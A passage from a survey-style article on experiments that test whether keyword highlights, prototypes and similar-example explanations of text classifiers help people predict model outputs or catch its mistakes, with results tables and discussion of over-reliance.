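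| Layer-wise relevance propagation, phrases | 0.26, 0.44 | −0.07, 0.12 | 0.08, 0.17 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, words | 0.13, 0.26 | 0.00, −0.03 | −0.02, −0.06 |
| Random words | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.02, −0.11 | 0.05, 0.01 |

LIME was the best method for guessing the label but no better than random words for the other two tasks on the reviews. It also scored 0.64 on confident predictions that were wrong, so three of its words usually suggested the wrong label to someone who could not see the text. Like LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score of a chosen label, but its single words scored about zero on wrong predictions for the reviews, so a label-dependent method doesn't necessarily reveal the label it explains.

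### Predicting what the model will do

None of the methods helped crowd workers see which network was better, though they should have if the keywords showed how each network worked. The poor network for reviews had stopped training after one pass through the data, and its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the good network. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also noticed that when two explanations were about equally sensible, people preferred the one with more highlighted text.

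In a stricter test, people predict a model's output on a text whose explanation they have not seen. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that in earlier experiments people had often seen an explanation of the same text they were asked about. LIME's explanation includes an estimate of the predicted probability, so people could get the answer from it.

Their own experiments used 32 trained undergraduates, film-review sentences and a table of personal data from which a model predicted income. In one version, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output on new texts, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations added, and repeated their predictions. In the other version, students saw a text, the model's prediction for it and an altered copy of the text. They predicted the model's output for the copy, first without an explanation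 of the original prediction and then with one. Half the altered copies got the same prediction as the original. The model classified half of the original texts correctly, so students could not succeed by always giving the true label.

On the film reviews, the students were right 62.7% of the time before seeing explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point and Anchors by 1.7, but the 95% confidence intervals extended nearly ten points either side of these estimates, so each method could have helped, hurt or made no difference. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points.

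One altered review suggests why LIME may do badly at this task. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but changed its prediction when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". LIME had given the three original words weights below 0.04, and the constant term in its surrogate model was 0.91. The weights may well have been right about the effect of deleting those words, but a student who used them to judge the replacements would have expected the prediction to stay the same.

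Hase and Bansal also tested a similarity-based method. They trained a network that compares each text with learned prototypes, 40 for each label in the film-review task, and scores label *c* by its closest prototype:

*score(c) = max exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²)*, over the prototypes *p* of label *c*

The explanation shows the prototype closest to the text's representation, *g(x)*, as a review, along with up to six words that made the new text similar to it. On film reviews this raised accuracy by 3.7 points, again with a margin of error of almost ten points either way. On altered inputs it raised accuracy by 9.5 points, which was statistically significant, but that figure combines the reviews with the income data. On new inputs accuracy fell by 2.6 points, well within the margin of error.

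The comparison with LIME has problems besides the small numbers. The prototype network is itself a classifier, so its explanations described a different model from the one LIME explained. It also predicts the label of the closest prototype, so the review it shows always has the predicted label.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a language model, GPT-5-mini, in place of people. GPT-5-mini read explanations of a question-answering model and predicted that model's answers to altered questions. Among explanations that put the highest-ranked evidence into words, whole sentences helped GPT-5-mini most. Rewriting the evidence as more fluent text brought only very small gains. Using a language model makes the test cheap to repeat, but a language model can easily keep 16 examples in its context, while some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering what they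 had learned from theirs.

### Deciding whether the prediction is right

When Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people to judge uncertain predictions, people mostly agreed with the network. On the reviews, people shown LIME's words scored 0.50 when the network was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. With random words, they scored 0.53 and −0.43. LIME's words, including those against the label, therefore helped no more than random ones. Phrases chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation did better on the abstracts, perhaps because a phrase keeps some of its context. In one product review, LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence for "positive", although the reviewer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably".

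People normally have the text as well. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that other workers had been paid to write. A linear classifier was 87% accurate at this. Each group of 80 workers saw one kind of help, and each worker judged 20 reviews:

| Shown with the review | Correct answers |
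|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and the classifier's accuracy | 74.6% |

The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights, using darker shades for larger weights, but did not show the weights' signs. The similar reviews were one genuine and one fake review from the training data. By design, neither kind of explanation revealed the label. When shown without the predicted label, highlights gave a small but significant improvement over no help, while similar reviews gave no significant improvement.

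Adding highlights to the label raised people's accuracy by over ten points, but mainly by making them follow the classifier more often. With highlights, they gave the classifier's answer 78.7% of the time. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they followed about 79% of its correct predictions and 74% of its wrong ones, so they had little ability to tell the two apart. People also followed the classifier significantly more often than with the label alone when the highlighted words were random (up to 73.4% of the time) or when they were told that the classifier was only 50% accurate.

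Following a classifier improves people's decisions when it is much more accurate than they are. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observe that the classifier had this advantage in every earlier study they reviewed in which explanations improved people's decisions. In each, the model alone would have done better than people with its help. Even the best of Lai and Tan's groups scored more than 12 points below the classifier.

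Bansal and colleagues chose texts on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They used LIME to explain RoBERTa's predictions on 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews. Each condition had about 100 crowd workers. Every group that received help saw the predicted label and the model's confidence. Some also saw highlights for the predicted label, and others saw highlights for both labels in different colours. A third task used law-school admission questions, and the researchers wrote the explanations for it themselves.

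With two labels, the two-colour display amounts to keeping the words with negative weights, which is the simplest way to fix a one-sided explanation. It did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. No kind of explanation improved on showing the confidence alone. For beer reviews, people were 82% accurate without help, 89% with the label and confidence, and 88% when highlights for the predicted label were added.

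Those averages combine opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining only the predicted label made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Critics of one-label explanations would expect this over-reliance. On the book reviews, however, when the model was wrong, the same kind of explanation made people about 5% more accurate than showing only the model's confidence did. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on it less.

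They also tried explaining both labels only when the model's confidence was below its median. People then agreed with these low-confidence predictions less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Highlights that one of the researchers picked by hand didn't raise accuracy significantly either, so LIME's choice of words was probably not the main obstacle.

This is weak evidence that one-label explanations do harm. For LIME, it rests on two sets of reviews with opposite results, and the model was wrong about only eight reviews in each. The experiment may also understate the danger, because everyone could see the model's confidence and read the whole review, whereas the hurried clinician whom Jethani and colleagues imagine reads only the highlighted passages. Similarly, of the workers who mentioned using the highlights, 27% for beer and 32% for books said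 they used them to read faster.

### What people like, and what newer classifiers change

Recent experiments with people have mostly collected opinions. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) returned to fake reviews and had 166 people compare highlighted words with explanations written by a language model. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour the written explanations, the averages were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness. The ratings for satisfaction, trust and understandability were so highly correlated that they probably reflect a single overall preference.

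The written explanations followed a prompt based on interviews about how people spot fake reviews. The reason given in one was that the reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. That is a good reason to doubt the review, but the classifier may not have relied on it. Naveed and colleagues did not test whether either kind of explanation helped people catch the classifier's mistakes.

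In *CafGa* (2025), people with no experience of such explanations built their own for language models' outputs, and experts compared them with the results of two automatic methods. This comparison also concerns how good an explanation seems. Cesarini and colleagues recorded how long 42 people took to classify film reviews with and without explanations, and which explanations they trusted. Only 2 of 39 chose LIME's as the most trustworthy, while 27 chose a list of the words that mattered most across all reviews. That list is the same for every review, so it is less informative about any one prediction.

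Asking people to rate explanations is a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations help them predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal had students rate explanations from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78, but almost no measured benefit.

The older task results come from classifiers that are weak by current standards. Nguyen's film classifier was 83% accurate and ignored word order, and Hase and Bansal's was 81% accurate. A better classifier is less likely to depend on "quentin", so guessing its label from its keywords would probably be easier, and a correct guess would be even weaker evidence that the keywords help people judge a prediction. Its remaining mistakes are likely to involve irony or long-range context, which a few separate words convey badly. Because those mistakes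 are rarer, people who follow the classifier without thinking will usually be right, which makes over-reliance harder to notice and study.

Fake reviews have also changed. Lai and Tan's training examples for workers included a fake review full of the word "my", and at least one worker learned to look for such words. Naveed and colleagues argue that genuine and AI-generated reviews now share much of their vocabulary, so highlighted words help readers little. People's tendency to follow a prediction because it comes with an explanation, even a random one, depends less on the classifier and may well persist.

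### Keywords against similar examples

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compare the two kinds of explanation most directly, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*. They asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while classifying short biographies and predicting incomes. Seeing weights for parts of the input did not make people more accurate than they were without the model, and led them to accept more of its mistakes. Two similar training examples reduced over-reliance, and people using them did better than either people or the model alone.

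The examples came with their true labels as well as the model's predictions, so people could see whether the model had been wrong about similar cases, which keywords don't show. The examples' advantage over keywords may therefore come from the true labels rather than from similarity. The study had 26 participants and two kinds of data, and Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin on tabular data in which examples did worse than feature weights at helping people decide when to rely on a model.

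The comparisons on text differ in nearly every respect:

| Experiment | Keywords | Similar examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | Largest weights of a linear classifier, unsigned | One genuine and one fake review | With the label, 72.5% correct for keywords and 69.7% for examples |
| Hase and Bansal | LIME | Closest prototype, with important words | Gains of 1.0 and 3.7 points on text, neither significant |
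| Chen and colleagues | Feature weights | Two training examples with true labels | Less over-reliance with examples, text and income data combined |

None of these experiments compared, on text alone, LIME's keywords with the nearest training texts in the same neural classifier's representation. Such a comparison would need many more participants than Hase and Bansal had. Their interval for LIME on text came from 190 responses, and narrowing it from ±10 points to ±3 would take roughly ten times as many responses.

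No one in these experiments saw keywords chosen by cosine similarity. Chen and Ji's raters saw only LIME's keywords, so it is unknown whether either kind of list is better at helping people guess a label, predict a model's output or catch a mistake. It is also untested whether people spot doubtful predictions better when the neighbours can have any label than when they must all have the predicted one.
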